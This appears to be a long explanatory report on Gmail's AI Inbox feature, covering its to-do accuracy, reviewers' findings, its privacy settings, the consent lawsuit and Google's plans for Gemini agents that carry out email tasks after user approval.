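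The "Mark done" button solves the problem for users who remember to click it. Google has not said whether AI Inbox still judges from reading an email that a task is complete. Archiving or deleting the source email probably removes the to-do, since AI Inbox filters out archived and deleted messages. It is also unclear how AI Inbox handles new information about a finished task. If Alex pays the coach's fee and clicks "Mark done", and the coach then raises the fee, Alex needs a new to-do for the difference.

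Users can dismiss suggestions they don't want with a separate option, "Remove to-do". The two buttons could give Google different information, since a finished task was probably a good suggestion and a removed one probably wasn't, but people who just want to clear the page may click either one. The menu beside each item also has positive and negative feedback buttons and a way to report unsafe suggestions.

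AI Inbox can also be out of date. Users can click "Refresh" to update it, but Google does not say how often the page updates by itself. If the coach's second email arrives after the last refresh, Alex will still see $60. For outdated information, Google's help page suggests checking the internet connection and whether the user is in the right account.

Smart features can take a few hours to start working, and new users may also wait up to seven days for their first items. The page may be empty during that week even if the user has things to do, so the deadline for a bill due in three days could pass before AI Inbox shows anything.

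### Test sets and source links

Barnes told Lichtenberg in an interview that Google guards against made-up or mistaken text by relying heavily on "evals", sets of tests its staff use to check AI output on a wide range of inputs. The aim is to keep the output grounded, meaning the source data supports what Gemini writes. For the tournament thread, such a test could compare Gemini's to-do with the coach's emails and Sam's reply.

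Grounding is hard to check. A test that only checks whether every number in a to-do appears in the source emails would accept $60 and $75, which are both wrong, and reject $15, the correct amount. A better test has to work through the thread as a person would. It also has to look for missing tasks, because an empty to-do list contains no false statements. Google has not published its tests for AI Inbox or their results, so outsiders can't tell how much of this the tests cover.

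The other safeguard is citations. Barnes said that exact citations in AI Overviews let people check the original source, and the links in AI Inbox work similarly. If a to-do lists a $75 payment, Alex can open the thread and find Sam's message about the $60.

That works only for items on the page. If Gemini had taken "I paid" to mean the matter was closed, AI Inbox would show no to-do or link, and Alex would have to find the thread in the ordinary inbox.

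## How well it works, and what users may miss

Google has published no accuracy figures for AI Inbox, and no outside group appears to have measured its accuracy. Google still calls AI Inbox a beta on its help page. Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google's staff check the output against test sets, but the company has not released the results. The best available evidence is a handful of reviews by journalists and a large experiment on a similar Microsoft product.

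Google has offered figures about demand instead. Besides the survey in which 85% of users preferred AI that draws on their own content, Munis reported a poll by Google Workspace and the Harris Poll in which 92% of knowledge workers aged 22 to 39 wanted personalized AI. In Google's internal data, 70% of business customers who used Help Me Write took Gemini's suggestion. But Help Me Write is a different tool from AI Inbox, and people can accept a draft that they then have to fix.

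In May, Google said that people who had used AI Inbox "love it", according to Android Authority's *Gmail's fancy AI Inbox is coming to more users* (2026). Those people were mostly testers Google had picked and subscribers on its most expensive plan. They may well have loved it, but people can love a to-do list that leaves out, for example, one bill in ten, especially if they haven't noticed the omission.

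### What reviewers found

Jay Peters of The Verge got AI Inbox on the evening of January 8, the day Google announced it, and wrote his review the next day after a few hours of use. He could try it only on his personal account, not on his much busier work account. He normally deals with each email as soon as he can and archives it. He let some build up for the test but still had only six.

AI Inbox guessed wrong about what mattered to Peters that day, and it turned his emails into a page he had to scroll down to read on his 13-inch laptop. He expected to keep using his own system but thought AI Inbox could help people who are less strict about managing their mail.

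A January 15 review in The New York Times (2026), also published as Oman Observer's *AI in gmail. Here’s what to know* (2026), was more favorable. The reviewer had been emailing a preschool about enrolling a daughter, and her pediatrician had sent a questionnaire to fill out. Marketing emails then piled up around these messages. AI Inbox listed two to-dos, replying to the preschool and filling out the questionnaire, and none of the marketing. This is a good result, but it covers one inbox in one week, and the reviewer doesn't say whether AI Inbox missed any other tasks.

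Brady Snyder, who reviewed AI Inbox for Android Authority in June, tested it the longest, using it for a few weeks. His inboxes hold more than 100,000 emails. AI Inbox reminded him of tasks he would have forgotten, and he could skim it in a few seconds, a few times a day. At other times the lists looked "barren", and they did not always match his partner's, even for emails both had received. He decided that "you can't count on the feature" for important dates and came to treat it as a safety net.

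None of these reviews covers a work inbox, and the two January tests are of an early version.

### Precision and recall

Peters complained about items he didn't need, and Snyder about items that were missing. Precision, the share of suggested to-dos that are right, measures the first problem. Recall, the share of real to-dos that the system suggests, measures the second.

Suppose the mail in a user's Primary tab one week contains 20 things the user needs to do. AI Inbox suggests 24 to-dos, and 18 of them are right.

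precision = 18 / 24 = 75%

recall = 18 / 20 = 90%

The user has six needless suggestions to dismiss, and two tasks don't appear on the page. If Google made AI Inbox stricter, so that it suggested only 13 to-dos, 12 of them right, precision would rise to 92%, but recall would fall to 60% and eight tasks would be missing. Because users notice needless suggestions but not missing tasks, a strict list will tend to seem more accurate than it is.

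Recall also depends on which tasks count. Suppose five more tasks arrived in other tabs or in attachments, which AI Inbox skips. In the first version, recall is still 18 out of 20, or 90%, for the mail AI Inbox considers, but only 18 out of 25, or 72%, for everything the user had to do. If Google ever publishes a recall figure, it will probably cover only the mail AI Inbox considers, although users care about all their tasks.

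Measuring recall requires reading all the mail, and none of the reviewers reported doing that. It is easiest for the people who need AI Inbox least. Peters could have done it in a few minutes, but Snyder would have had to read weeks of messages that he was using AI Inbox to avoid. Someone else couldn't have done it very well for him either, since Lucca's experiment found that other people often can't tell which emails the owner of an inbox needs to answer.

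### What a missed bill costs

Dismissing a needless suggestion takes a few seconds, while missing a bill can mean a late fee. Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Say that a needless suggestion wastes 10 cents' worth of the user's time and that the late fee is $30. The user would notice four bills out of five without any help, so leaving a bill off the page costs $6 on average. If p is the chance that an email contains a bill to pay, then AI Inbox should show it when, in cents,

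p × 600 > (1 − p) × 10

This holds whenever p is above about 1.6%, so with these numbers AI Inbox should show an email even if it has only a 1 in 60 chance of being a real bill.

Applying that rule to a whole inbox would work very badly. The page could fill up with dozens of needless suggestions for each real one, which is roughly the inbox the user was trying to get away from. The calculation assumes each needless suggestion costs a fixed 10 cents, but the cost rises as they accumulate. By the sixtieth, the user has stopped reading carefully and may miss a bill and pay the late fee, even if AI Inbox has listed every real task.

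Gmail sets no limit on the number of to-dos, so a list can get this long. Good ranking helps more than a fixed limit would, because a user with 15 real tasks needs to see all 15. A long list does much less harm if the bill due tomorrow is at the top and the doubtful items are at the bottom.

Snyder thought AI Inbox "probably filters out too much", whereas Peters had found five months earlier that it showed too much. Google may have made the filter stricter in between, but their inboxes were too different for the comparison to show that. Peters's page was also long partly because it included archived mail, which Google now says it excludes.

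A to-do can also describe a real task but get the details wrong, which may be worse than leaving the task out. In emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn't Hallucinate Flight Changes*, Andrew Bonar describes a similar error in a different Gmail feature, a card that summarizes a flight booking. The card showed a departure time of 1:15 PM in red beside a crossed-out 3:20 PM, as if the airline had moved the flight. The airline hadn't changed anything, but Gmail's AI had combined the two legs of the trip and crossed out the time of the return flight.

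The card also listed the flight as 25 minutes long, which should have been a clue. But it looked official, and Bonar checked the weather for a cause and looked into whether the airline owed him compensation. In a precision score, this error counts the same as a needless reminder to answer a newsletter, even though it could lead a traveler to rearrange a day.

### Why tidy and crowded inboxes get opposite verdicts

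By the time Peters opened AI Inbox, he had already made his six emails into a to-do list. He knows his plans best, so AI Inbox had little to add and could be wrong in several ways. Snyder had done little sorting, so every correct item AI Inbox listed helped.

This difference can be large, as with the stricter version of AI Inbox from the earlier example, which has 60% recall. If two users each have 20 real tasks in a week, the one with the crowded inbox might notice 10 unaided, and the one with the tidy inbox 19.

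| Average tasks noticed, out of 20 | Ordinary inbox only | AI Inbox only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded inbox | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Tidy inbox | 19 | 12 | 19.6 |

Even a mediocre AI Inbox helps the first user, and it helps much more when used alongside the ordinary inbox than in place of it. The second user has to read another page every day to gain less than one task a week, and would lose seven tasks a week by relying on AI Inbox alone.

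The last column assumes that AI Inbox is just as likely to catch a task the user would overlook as one the user would notice. Gemini caught a parking warning that Snyder might have missed because of its vague subject line. But people and software may overlook the same things, such as a short email from a stranger, and then using both would help less than the table suggests.

Barnes told Peters that people were using AI Inbox to complement their main inbox. Based on these numbers, that is the better way to use it, whichever kind of inbox someone has.

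### Whether AI saves time on email

There is good evidence that AI can reduce the time people spend on email, but it comes from a competitor's product. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A randomly chosen half got Copilot for six months. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than Google's old comparison of employees who used Priority Inbox with those who didn't.

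The workers had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by an average of 1.3 hours, including the 10% who never used it. In the May 2025 version of the paper, people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. The researchers credited the whole effect to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

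A November 2025 revision of the paper by Dillon and colleagues put the saving at two hours a week for the 80% of workers with access who used the tool. An earlier version put the effect of having access, whether or not workers used the tool, at 1.4 hours. That is probably the fairer number, because the estimates for users have shifted with the definition of a user, while the effect of access has been steady.

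Copilot also led regular users to handle their mail in fewer sittings, which gave them almost four more hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. The New York Times reviewer expected a similar change from AI Inbox, with people looking at an overview now and then instead of checking their mail all day.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with data from 56 of the firms, examined whether workers missed anything. Workers without Copilot read about 164 emails a week. Those with access read about 9 fewer, and those who used it read about 24 fewer. Yet people with access replied to almost as many conversations, 13.3 a week compared with 13.5, and did so 18 minutes sooner on average. The researchers concluded that Copilot was helping people sort their mail "rather than facilitating inattention".

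That is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers could not see what any email contained, so they could not tell whether the unread ones mattered. A missed electricity bill, for example, would not show up as a missing reply, because it needs none. Replies did fall by about 4% among people who used Copilot, which chance would not easily explain, but the later paper, which covered more firms, found no clear drop.

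The experiment also doesn't show how much time AI Inbox saves. Copilot's closest feature to AI Inbox was flagging emails that needed a response, but it also summarized threads, answered questions about mail and drafted replies. The time saved came from all of these together. The workers in the experiment were employees of large firms, while the reviews of AI Inbox come from people dealing with matters such as preschools and parking.

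The study may also have missed time people spent asking about email in Copilot's separate chat window, because the researchers counted email time from the moment someone opened a message. A fair test of AI Inbox would have to include the time people spend reading the AI Inbox page itself.

### The mail that AI Inbox leaves out

Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's School of Computing Technologies, told Information Age in January that AI Inbox would become many people's default way of dealing with email and that "things not surfaced in that layer will be ignored". McKay said people almost always start with whatever is at the top of a page.

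In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) describes managing his inbox with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Google. They summarize his important mail every morning and keep a checklist of what he needs to answer and by when. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking his inbox as well. A few months later he was comfortable relying on them, and he jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this" is the new excuse for not answering someone.

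Siegler trusts the agents partly because they are good at filtering out unimportant email, which he can judge from what they show him. He has a much harder time judging what they miss. Since he stopped checking his inbox, he may learn of a missed email only if the sender writes again. In the table above, he has moved from "Both" to the AI-only column. His agents' recall may be far better than the 60% in the example, but he has no way of knowing whether it is.

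Google's defenders can fairly reply that the ordinary inbox is still there, and that it was never a reliable way to notice things. A message that arrives on Monday morning can be 200 messages down by Wednesday. Siegler used to clear his inbox each day by snoozing most of it, and he thinks he probably spent more time managing email than answering it. Snyder's inbox, with over 100,000 emails, surely hid plenty before Gemini was involved. AI Inbox should be compared with how people actually read their mail, which they often do badly.

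This reply is convincing for people with crowded inboxes, but it leaves out what people believe about their mail. Someone with 4,000 unread emails knows that something important may be among them, but has much less reason to wonder when looking at a short list with nothing urgent on it. An empty page looks the same whether there is nothing to do or Gemini missed something. Skimming the ordinary inbox every few days would catch some of those misses, but the people who find AI Inbox useful are probably the ones who least want to do that.

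### Writing for the AI

McKay expects people to start writing emails "in ways that work well for AI, rather than for other people", and "AI optimisation" to become the new skill in email marketing.

Some of this could improve email. When a school starts a message with "Please return the form by Friday, November 13", both Gemini and parents can find the request and its deadline more easily. A plumber who wants to be paid on time has a reason to put the amount and due date in the email, not just in an attachment that AI Inbox doesn't support.

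AI Inbox ignores the Promotions tab, so marketers would first have to get their mail into Primary and then make it read like a task. "Your $20 credit expires tomorrow, confirm your account to keep it" has an action and a deadline, and the offer may be genuine. Google has not explained how AI Inbox distinguishes an offer like this from a real obligation. Fraudsters have the same incentive to imitate a bill.

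No one seems to have measured whether AI Inbox has changed how senders write. EMARKETER's *Google's Gmail AI overhaul could shake up email marketing* appeared the week after the announcement, but it was forecasting the effects of a product that only selected testers had. Even now, AI Inbox reaches only paying users in the United States, so most companies have little reason to rewrite their emails for it. They would have much more reason if Google gave it to free Gmail users.

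McKay described a coming race between marketers, who want people's attention, and Google, which decides where it goes. McKay thought the ideal product would let people set their own priorities, and Snyder asked for much the same thing. If users could tell AI Inbox to always show emails from the school and never show emails from shops, marketers would gain much less from clever wording.

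## What data it uses and what users can control

To build a user's AI Inbox, Gemini has to read their mail, which may include medical results, bank notices and other people's private news. Google promises not to train Gemini on this mail or use it for ads. Outsiders can check the settings Google offers, but not what happens to the mail inside its systems.

### What it reads

In January, Google told Android Authority that AI Inbox worked only within Gmail and couldn't use data from Google's other apps. For example, if a dentist emailed a calendar invitation, AI Inbox could use the invitation but couldn't check the user's Google Calendar for other events that day.

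That limit has since loosened. AI Inbox now links to-dos to files and chats. In May, Android Authority reported new buttons for updating Calendar entries, and by October, according to Mehta, AI Inbox could draw on other Google apps.

Some of these features need less access than they seem to. If a colleague writes "Please check the budget by Thursday" and includes a link to a Google Sheet, AI Inbox can copy that link into a to-do without opening the sheet. Gemini would have to read the sheet to add that two rows are still empty. Similarly, a button can add a date from an email to Calendar without reading the events already there. But Gemini has probably searched the user's chats to find the ones it links to, since chat messages don't usually arrive by email.

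AI Inbox may have access to more data in Workspace accounts. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system, announced in April, that lets Gemini use Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive for "all of your generative AI tasks within Workspace". If that includes AI Inbox, the January limit no longer applies to these accounts. But the October post that Releasebot republished describes AI Inbox as working from email and doesn't mention the other apps. Google says that Gemini uses only content the user has permission to view, so it shouldn't show an employee a salary spreadsheet that only managers can open.

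### Where the processing happens

Google says Gemini processes mail in an "engineered privacy" environment. In January, 9to5Google described this as a private space for the user's information, with a "secure boundary" that data doesn't leave. Google does not appear to have explained how the boundary works or which of its employees, if any, can see the data inside it.

Gemini most likely reads mail for AI Inbox on Google's servers, where Gmail already stores it. Google describes a dedicated processing environment, not the user's device. Google's help page also puts AI Inbox under the Google Cloud Terms of Service, and AI Inbox needs an internet connection to stay up to date. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gmail is getting a Gemini-inspired overhaul with AI priorities* (2026) reported that AI Inbox uses "on-device AI smarts", which would mean the processing happens on the user's own phone or computer,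 but this is almost certainly a mistake.

### What Google keeps

In April, Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) said that Gemini in Gmail "does not retain your data" and that it processes what the user asks for, "then leaves your inbox". Barnes said in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* that when Gemini leaves the room, "all information about your inbox evaporates".

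That description fits a tool that summarizes a thread when the user asks, but in AI Inbox, Gemini prepares a whole page without a specific request. Gmail shows when it last refreshed that page, and the "Mark done" button would be useless if Gmail didn't save which tasks the user had finished. So Google must keep the to-dos, or some record of them, for at least a while. This need not contradict its promise, since Gmail could store the list while Gemini retains nothing. But Google hasn't said how long it keeps the list, or whether deleting an email also deletes the text Gemini wrote about it.

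BGR attended Google's January briefing, and its article *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI* raised similar questions about how long Google kept the information Gemini collected and whether people ever reviewed it. Google's April statement answered the first question in general terms but did not mention human review.

### Training and advertising

Google does not use Workspace data to train or improve the models behind Gemini, Search and other systems outside Workspace "without permission", according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Slides, Sheets, Meet, Vids & Pics protects your data*. The promise is limited to those outside systems and to use without permission. "Workspace" here means apps such as Gmail and Docs, so the promise also covers people with personal accounts.

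Google can still use mail to improve Gmail. According to its help page on smart features, "your data may be used to improve these features" when they are on. Google cites Smart Compose, which suggests text as people type, as a feature it developed with the help of aggregated Gmail data. Turning a setting off stops further use of this kind, but Google may keep what it has already learned. Google could therefore study how people use to-dos to improve AI Inbox without breaking its promise about Gemini, but it hasn't said whether it does.

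Google says it does not "collect, scan, or use" Workspace content for advertising. A spokesperson told Wilson, in *Discover Gmail’s new AI features transforming your inbox*, that Gmail's AI features do "not involve ads or commingling with core Search" and run separately from the Gemini assistant.

That separation may not last. Barnes told Wilson he could imagine Gemini planning a vacation based on what Gmail reveals about a person's tastes, usual budget and travel companions. On January 14, six days after announcing AI Inbox, Google introduced a similar feature called Personal Intelligence. It lets the Gemini app draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026).

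Personal Intelligence is optional and works only with personal accounts. When people use it to share their mail with the Gemini app, the app's terms apply, and Google may use the data to train and improve its models. The same can happen when someone shares a screenshot of an email with the app. If someone uses AI Inbox and also connects Gmail to the Gemini app, different rules therefore apply to the same emails in each product.

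Google says independent auditors check its privacy practices against international standards. That is some reassurance, but these general audits may not cover details such as how long Gmail keeps a to-do. Google also has a lot to lose if it breaks a written promise, which is a good reason to believe the promises it has made but doesn't help with the questions it hasn't answered.

### Turning it off

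Users can hide AI Inbox with a checkbox, but Google does not say that this stops Gemini from preparing the page. To withdraw permission for the processing, users have to turn off smart features, which Google divides into three settings.

| Setting | What the user loses by turning it off |
|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet | Automatic sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions; Smart Compose; suggested quick replies; summary cards for trips and packages |
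| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini's summaries and drafts; events from Gmail in Calendar; personalized search in apps such as Drive |
| Smart features in other Google products | Restaurant reservations in Maps; suggested tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet; Personal Intelligence |

The question-answering tool in Gmail search needs both settings in the top two rows, and AI Inbox probably does too. If so, a user who likes the tabs but doesn't want Gemini can turn off only "Smart features in Google Workspace". They would also lose conveniences such as flights appearing in Calendar automatically. A change to a setting applies on every device where the user is signed in.

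The settings are off by default for people in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For Workspace accounts, the default depends on where the organization's domain is based, and the settings are on by default everywhere else, according to Google's page for administrators. Google is less clear about personal accounts in the United States. Its help page lists only the regions where the settings are off by default, which implies that they are on elsewhere, but users have reported different experiences. In *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, Brinkmann (2025) found them on in one of his accounts despite the regional rule.

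### What administrators can do

According to Google's October post, "There is no admin control for this feature." Workspace administrators can turn smart features off by default for everyone in the organization, but any employee can turn them back on.

Google lets administrators of certain editions turn Gemini off in Gmail alone, for everyone or only for some departments. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, lists these editions as Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and a few education plans. A small law firm on Business Standard can get AI Inbox but not this switch. Alamo advises such firms to decide which inboxes should have AI, starting with those that handle client money, health information or legal matters, and to tell staff what they decide.

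Administrators can also stop Workspace Intelligence from searching a source such as Gmail or Drive, but employees can still point Gemini to a particular file. Google says that Help Me Write and AI answers in search require access to Gmail through Workspace Intelligence, but it doesn't list this requirement for AI Inbox. An administrator who needs to keep Gemini away from client mail would be wise to test these settings on one account before relying on them.

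### The dispute over training

In November 2025, weeks before Google announced AI Inbox, many Gmail users came to believe that Google was training Gemini on their mail. On November 20, the security company Malwarebytes published an article making that claim, and the technology YouTuber Dave Jones warned in a post that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" users to letting it access their messages. The post reached 7.9 million viewers, according to PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash*.

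Google denied it the next day. Its spokesperson Jenny Thomson called the reports misleading and said "we do not use your Gmail content for training our Gemini AI model", as quoted in VICE's *Google Says Gmail Doesn’t Use Emails to Train AI*. She added that Google had not changed anyone's settings and that smart features had existed for many years.

Malwarebytes corrected its article on November 22. In Malwarebytes' *[Correction] Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025), the company said it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding" and blamed Google's vague new wording for part of the confusion. The correction was incomplete, because the article still tells readers further down to turn off both groups of settings "or AI training may continue".

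The training claim has no good evidence, and Malwarebytes was right to withdraw it. The complaint about consent is harder to dismiss. Brinkmann pointed out that smart features did not include Gemini until 2025, so the setting someone turned on years ago to get Smart Compose could now cover Gemini too. Google could truthfully say it hadn't changed the setting, even though the setting now allowed more.

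Lauren Weinstein, who runs a long-standing privacy mailing list, makes a harsher case in *Google's utterly evil Gemini spying on Gmail users* (2026). Weinstein writes that Google's pop-ups led people to agree by accident while trying to dismiss them, and that neither of the settings needed to undo this clearly mentions Gemini. Google answers that dividing the settings gives users "more choice and control" over their data. That is true for users who study the settings, but it doesn't help those who never realized they had agreed.

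### The lawsuit

Two users have sued Google in federal court in California over consent. Their complaint in *Thele v. Google* says the company used to let people opt in to Gemini but switched it on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around October 10, 2025, according to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025). That claim contradicts Google's statement that it had not changed anyone's settings.

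Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on July 7, 2026. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reported that the users had described what Gemini could do with people's data but had not alleged that it had affected their own. According to the lawyer Wen, the court also noted that the users could avoid future harm by turning the feature off. The court did not decide whether Google had switched Gemini on without asking, or whether that would be legal.

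The judge let the users amend their complaint, and MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on August 18 that they had filed the new version. The judge does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

People who can't see what Gemini does with their mail will find it hard to prove that it used a particular message. Wise gave "personalized suggestions" as one example of what the users could have pointed to, and the to-dos in AI Inbox are personalized suggestions. But people who pay for AI Inbox and open it would struggle to argue that they never agreed to it.

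### Other people's messages

The people who write to them don't have the same control. In the tournament example, Gemini reads Sam's message about the $60 because Alex uses AI Inbox, even if Sam has turned off smart features or doesn't use Gmail. If someone in London, where the settings are off by default, emails a friend in Chicago, Gemini can still summarize the email for the friend.

Gmail has long scanned incoming mail to sort it, and people have always been free to show their letters to an assistant. But the California law at the center of the lawsuit bans secretly recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved (Insurance Journal, 2025). If a court decided that the law covers Gemini's reading of email, Alex's consent alone might not be enough.

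For now, Google gives Sam no setting that keeps messages out of Alex's AI Inbox. AI Inbox doesn't support encrypted email, so Sam could encrypt them, but few parents would encrypt an email about a tournament fee.

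## From suggesting tasks to carrying them out

In March 2026, Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google plans to let Gmail do more on its users' behalf in stages. AI Inbox is still at the first stage. Tasks in Gemini, a separate Google product, can already send email from a user's Gmail account.

### Barnes's three stages

The move from suggesting tasks to doing them has three stages, which this report calls assistance, approval and autopilot. At first, AI writes and the user decides what to send. Barnes called the user the "ultimate arbiter" and gave suggested replies as an example. According to Wilson, Gmail shows a suggested reply in gray under an email, and tapping it turns it into an ordinary draft that the user can edit. Later, Gmail would propose actions and carry them out once the user approved. Eventually, users could put some kinds of email on autopilot, with instructions such as "for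 emails like this, send this email automatically".

AI Inbox suggests to-dos, but Alex still has to do them. It has not reached the approval stage, where Gemini would do a task once Alex said yes.

Barnes expected the change to come as the models improve, and he said that handing control to an AI assistant would always be optional.

### What AI Inbox gained in May

In January, the reply button beside a to-do only opened the right email thread. Kim announced in May that AI Inbox would also write a draft based on the context, link to a file the user needed to review, and let users mark a to-do as done or dismiss it. Not every to-do gets a draft or a link; according to Android Authority, Google says that certain tasks involving a follow-up email or a document "could" come with one.

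One of Wilson's examples from January was a to-do for sending a dog's vaccination records to its daycare. AI Inbox might now write the email, but the owner would still have to find the records, attach them and click "Send". The new file links probably wouldn't help, since a vet is more likely to have sent a PDF than a Google Doc.

A draft like this is still assistance because nothing leaves the account until the user sends it. Suppose Maya's coach asks whether she can play on both days of the tournament, and the draft says yes. Alex knows that Maya has a birthday party on Sunday and corrects the answer before sending it. If Alex sends the draft unread, the coach gets a wrong answer, but Alex had the chance to read and correct it.

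The task controls don't carry out anything either. When Alex clicks "Mark done", Gmail takes Alex's word for it that the task is finished.

### The unreleased "Start with Gemini" button

In October, code in the Gmail app suggested that Google was working on the approval stage for AI Inbox. After a post on X by Abhishek Yadav, Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, searched the September 28 version of the app and found labels for buttons and messages that users couldn't yet see. Put in order, they describe how Gemini might handle a to-do:

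1. A "Start with Gemini" button appears beside the to-do, and the user taps it.
2. The to-do changes to "In progress". Another button, "View progress", probably shows what Gemini has done so far.
3. If Gemini lacks a detail or needs a decision, the to-do changes to "Needs your input", and a "Give input" button lets the user answer.
4. When Gemini has finished its part, the to-do changes to "Ready for review".

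Gangwar expects that users will be able to approve or reject Gemini's changes at the end, and that Gemini will wait for confirmation before sending any email. That seems likely, but the labels aren't enough to confirm it. "Ready for review" could describe an unsent reply, which the user can still delete, or an appointment that Gemini has already booked. Gangwar published no labels for a stop button or a failed task, though Google may have put those elsewhere or not written them yet.

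Companies often put text in an app for features they later change or drop, and Gangwar warned that this one might never reach the public. Google does not appear to have launched it by early December. A June copy of the AI Inbox help page gives "View" and "Reply" as examples of action buttons and includes no option for handing a to-do to Gemini.

### What Tasks in Gemini does

Google already offers much of this in the Gemini app. It announced an agent called Gemini Spark on May 19, in the same post as the AI Inbox additions. In October it moved Spark to the app's home screen and labeled the button "Task" (Kerns, 2026, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*). Google now calls the feature Tasks, which is easy to confuse with Google Tasks, its older to-do list app.

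At first only paying subscribers could use Tasks. On November 17, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that it was free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. In early December Google added 184 more markets, according to Simons (2026) in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*. Woodward said he hoped to bring it to Europe next.

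To use Tasks, a person opens the Gemini app, switches from Chat to Task and describes what they want. In the United States, they can also text Gemini or forward an email to it. Gemini then works through the steps, using other Google apps and the web.

A Google help page from before the name change, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, lists what the agent can do in each app. In Gmail, it can search and summarize threads, write drafts, reply, forward messages and apply labels. In Calendar, it can find a time that suits everyone, answer invitations, and create, move or cancel events. It can also read and edit files in Drive.

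The November release let Gemini phone businesses in the United States, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Gemini can also sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay by card. Google says Gemini still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

### When Tasks asks for approval

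Google designed the agent to ask before it sends a message, changes the user's data, buys something or submits a web form, according to the help page. Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that it also needs approval before it gives out payment details or private account information. Users can set a spending limit.

Gemini does not always ask first. For example, it can change many items at once in a user's private Google Tasks lists without asking. Google says only that Gemini asks before "certain actions". Once a user has connected Gmail, the promise to ask covers what Gemini changes or sends, not each email it reads.

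Google has also reduced how often users have to step in. In August, it told users on the help page not to type payment details into a task and said that Gemini might have them take over the browser to enter the details themselves. By November, Gemini could pay with a card stored in the user's Google account after the user approved the purchase.

Part of Tasks is nearly automatic. Users can set up what Google calls a Gmail monitor, which starts a task whenever an email matching a filter arrives. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of an email from the user's manager that contains an action item. In that example, Gemini helps with the item and drafts a reply, but the user still sends it.

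Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline. It adds that "some tasks" may require confirmation, which implies that others do not. It advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

### Whether Tasks is part of AI Inbox

Google does not appear to have connected the two products. Kim announced them under separate headings, and neither product's help page mentions the other. Tasks is free in about 190 markets, while AI Inbox requires a paid plan and works only in the United States. Kim had promised a preview of Tasks for businesses, but in July Google still limited it to personal accounts, so an employee with AI Inbox at work may not have Tasks there.

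For now, Alex has to move a to-do from AI Inbox to Gemini manually, either by describing it in the Gemini app or by forwarding the email. The Gemini app has its own data terms, so this can change which rules apply to the message. AI Inbox may keep listing a to-do after Gemini has finished it by phone.

The hidden labels in the Gmail app could be for a feature that links suggesting tasks to carrying them out. One is for an "Open task" button, which might open the task in the Gemini app. The labels are also consistent with Google building a separate agent inside Gmail.

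### Rescheduling a dentist appointment

This invented example adapts the dentist to-do from Google's January demonstration. On Monday, November 16, Alex's dentist's office emails to say that the dentist will be away on Thursday, when Alex has a checkup. The office offers Friday at 10 a.m. or the following Tuesday at 4 p.m. and asks Alex to reply with a choice. Alex's calendar shows a work meeting on Friday at 10 and nothing on Tuesday afternoon.

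When AI Inbox only assists, it lists the to-do and may add a draft reply. Google hasn't said whether AI Inbox checks Calendar before drafting, so the draft might accept Friday. Alex checks the calendar, changes the draft to Tuesday, sends it and moves the calendar event by hand.

When actions need approval, Alex asks Tasks to move the checkup to whichever time is free. Gemini finds the email and the Friday meeting, then drafts a reply accepting Tuesday. It needs Alex's permission before it sends the reply and moves the event. Gemini Agent, an earlier Google tool, has a similar approval step. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, users review each planned action and tap "Confirm" or "Decline", or tap "Confirm all" to approve the whole list at once.

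Suppose Alex has to drive Maya to soccer practice on Tuesday at 4 but never put it on the calendar, so Gemini has no record of it. Alex sees "Tuesday" in the proposed reply and declines to send it, so the mistake never reaches the dentist's office.

With autopilot, Alex would have written a rule months earlier that told Gemini to accept the first free time whenever the dentist's office needs to move an appointment. Gemini would reply within minutes, and Alex might not find out until that evening that the new time clashes with soccer practice. Google has not announced this option for AI Inbox. A Gmail monitor in Tasks could start the work, but Google designed Tasks to ask before it sends a message.

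| | Assistance | Approval | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read | The office's email and possibly Calendar | The email, related threads and Calendar | New emails, to see which ones match the rule, then the same data as for approval |
| Permissions | Smart features turned on | Smart features turned on, Gmail and Calendar connected to Gemini, and a yes to each important action | The same settings, plus standing permission to send replies and move events |
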